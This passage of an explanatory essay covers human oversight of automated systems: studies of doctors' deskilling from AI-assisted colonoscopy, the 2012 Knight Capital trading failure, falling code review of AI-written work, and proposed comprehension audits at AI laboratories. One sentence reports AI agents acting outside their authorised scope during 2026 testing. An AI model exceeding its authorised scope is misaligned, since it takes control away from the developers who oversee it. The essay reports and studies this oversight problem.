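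The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors in four Polish centres performed without the AI system once they had begun to use it regularly with other patients. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The estimated fall is 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

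The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming. But nobody assigned patients or periods at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI system arrived. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist they were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. One would also expect this pattern if some centres' rates had been high by chance in the three months beforehand.

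A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

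| | Before | With the AI system | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have temporarily lost some skill. They worked without the AI system on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the system than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The less experienced ones gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

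The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. If their measures are comparable, a fall from 28% to about 24% among experienced doctors would be within both studies' margins of error. So a modest loss of skill is possible, but neither study establishes one.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average did not save a significant amount of time. Because the developers were randomly assigned, most of the doubts about the Polish study don't apply here. But the experiment tested skills that people were still learning, and an experienced programmer who starts to use AI may keep what he already knows.

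### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Even a skilled overseer can be too slow. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a program with no intelligence. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the causes found by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates that trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

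Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had switched Power Peg on. A technician did not install the code on one of the servers, and nobody checked his work.

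When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had its counter. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more of some stocks than it had sold, and had sold about $3.15 billion more of others than it had bought. It lost about $10 million for each minute the router ran. A human clerk making the same error would have produced only a few duplicate trades. The router magnified the error by repeating it quickly, without the compounding growth that makes delay so dangerous in an unstable system.

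Speed was only one of the failures. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Later, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy. They couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Meanwhile, the router stayed connected to the market because Knight had no procedure for halting it or clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

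| Failure | At Knight | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Staff did not act on 97 e-mails | Alerts that reach someone whose job is to answer them |
| Understanding | Staff removed the code that worked | Tests of old code before anyone changes or reuses it |
| Speed | The router traded faster than staff could diagnose it | An automatic stop when more orders leave than customers placed |
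| Authority | Staff had no clear guidance on disconnecting | A written rule on who disconnects the system, and when |

A simple program that compared the orders leaving Knight's router with those entering it could have stopped the losses without anyone understanding Power Peg, but Knight had no such program. This is encouraging for people in charge of machines they don't fully understand, because a limit on a system's effects can be much simpler than the system. Such a limit works best where stopping the system does little harm. A broker can stop trading for an hour, but an aircraft in the air has to be stabilised instead, as Bainbridge pointed out.

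A limit also has to cover the failure that occurs. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. It tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) criticised Knight for reacting only to the exact problem that had occurred. It fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

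### Research that AI writes and people approve

The companies that develop the most advanced AI now also have a large volume of AI work to oversee. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also estimated that in August 2026 its Claude models "led" 26% of its research and development, and at least collaborated in more than 90% of it. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, makes corrections along the way and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do this without understanding the result. The 26% therefore measures how much work Anthropic delegates, and by itself is little evidence of how well anyone checks that work.

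Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is moving towards a stage of automation in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, mostly started by Claude, and people "monitor by exception", looking only when something seems wrong. Bainbridge thought people could not do a job much like this without good alarms. These accounts are anecdotes, and they do not show how many errors get through.

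Bodkin and colleagues looked for better evidence in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter from 224 organisations, and compared early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes automatically, the review rate fell below 30%.

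Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for other changes. If output nearly triples while comments per line fall to between a third and a half of their earlier level, reviewers are writing roughly as many comments as before, or slightly more. This is what one would expect if reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more code. The calculation is rough, since the two figures describe different groups of changes. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because good code needs fewer and a reviewer may read carefully without writing anything.

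Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes things that experts could not understand. This seems likely for code. Hiring more reviewers or slowing the output would help with volume, but neither would help a programmer understand the tax code.

In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope during testing, and some developers paused training in response. Bodkin and colleagues observe that recent high-profile incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at release would have come too late.

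Bodkin and colleagues also write that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The claim covers protocols such as debate, not the automatic reviews that Cherny describes among Anthropic's safeguards, which could count as scalable oversight in a loose sense. They do not back the claim with a survey of what laboratories do, and companies keep much of their practice private, so a laboratory might use such a protocol without saying so. Outsiders would then have no results by which to judge how well it worked.

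### Testing whether anyone understands

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether the people who approve AI-written research understand it. Independent auditors would choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, then question the people responsible at short notice. The meeting would last perhaps ninety minutes and resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. The staff could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer the questions. For every important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to explain it adequately. If nobody could, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody did. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything.

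Auditors could examine only a sample. If 25% of all pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. This is enough to discover that a laboratory has a general problem, which is the purpose, but not to find every dangerous piece of work. If 250 of a laboratory's 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 17 random audits would typically catch about four of them.

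The audits would probably make people more attentive as well. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But Bodkin and colleagues have not piloted the audits, and they admit that their grading criteria need refinement. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. People who understand a piece of work can still overlook a mistake in it. Knight's technician, for example, might have explained the new code perfectly and still missed the eighth server.

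A more basic limit is that auditors deliberately don't ask why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can yet fully answer. They ask about the design, the code, the process and the results. A team could therefore pass and still be unable to predict what its model will do. If AI-written research one day becomes too difficult for anyone to explain, every audit of it would fail, and the laboratory would have to give up either the research or the rule. Bainbridge accepted the same kind of tradeoff when she wrote that a computer may have to work less efficiently so that people can follow it. A laboratory will find that tradeoff harder to accept if its competitors don't accept it.

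The audits would give someone the authority to stop the work, which understanding alone does not. The law often treats authority as the main safeguard. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively and that they stay alert to automation bias. Its data protection rules restrict purely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and regulators do not accept a token human review. The World Economic Forum's article objects that a law can guarantee that someone can intervene, but not that he can tell when he should. The programmer can reject the tax code but still doesn't know whether he should. If he approves it and it fails, he may take the blame for something he couldn't understand or control, a position that Bodkin and colleagues, following the researcher Madeleine Elish, call a "moral crumple zone".

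Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes testing whether the staff understand the work they approve.
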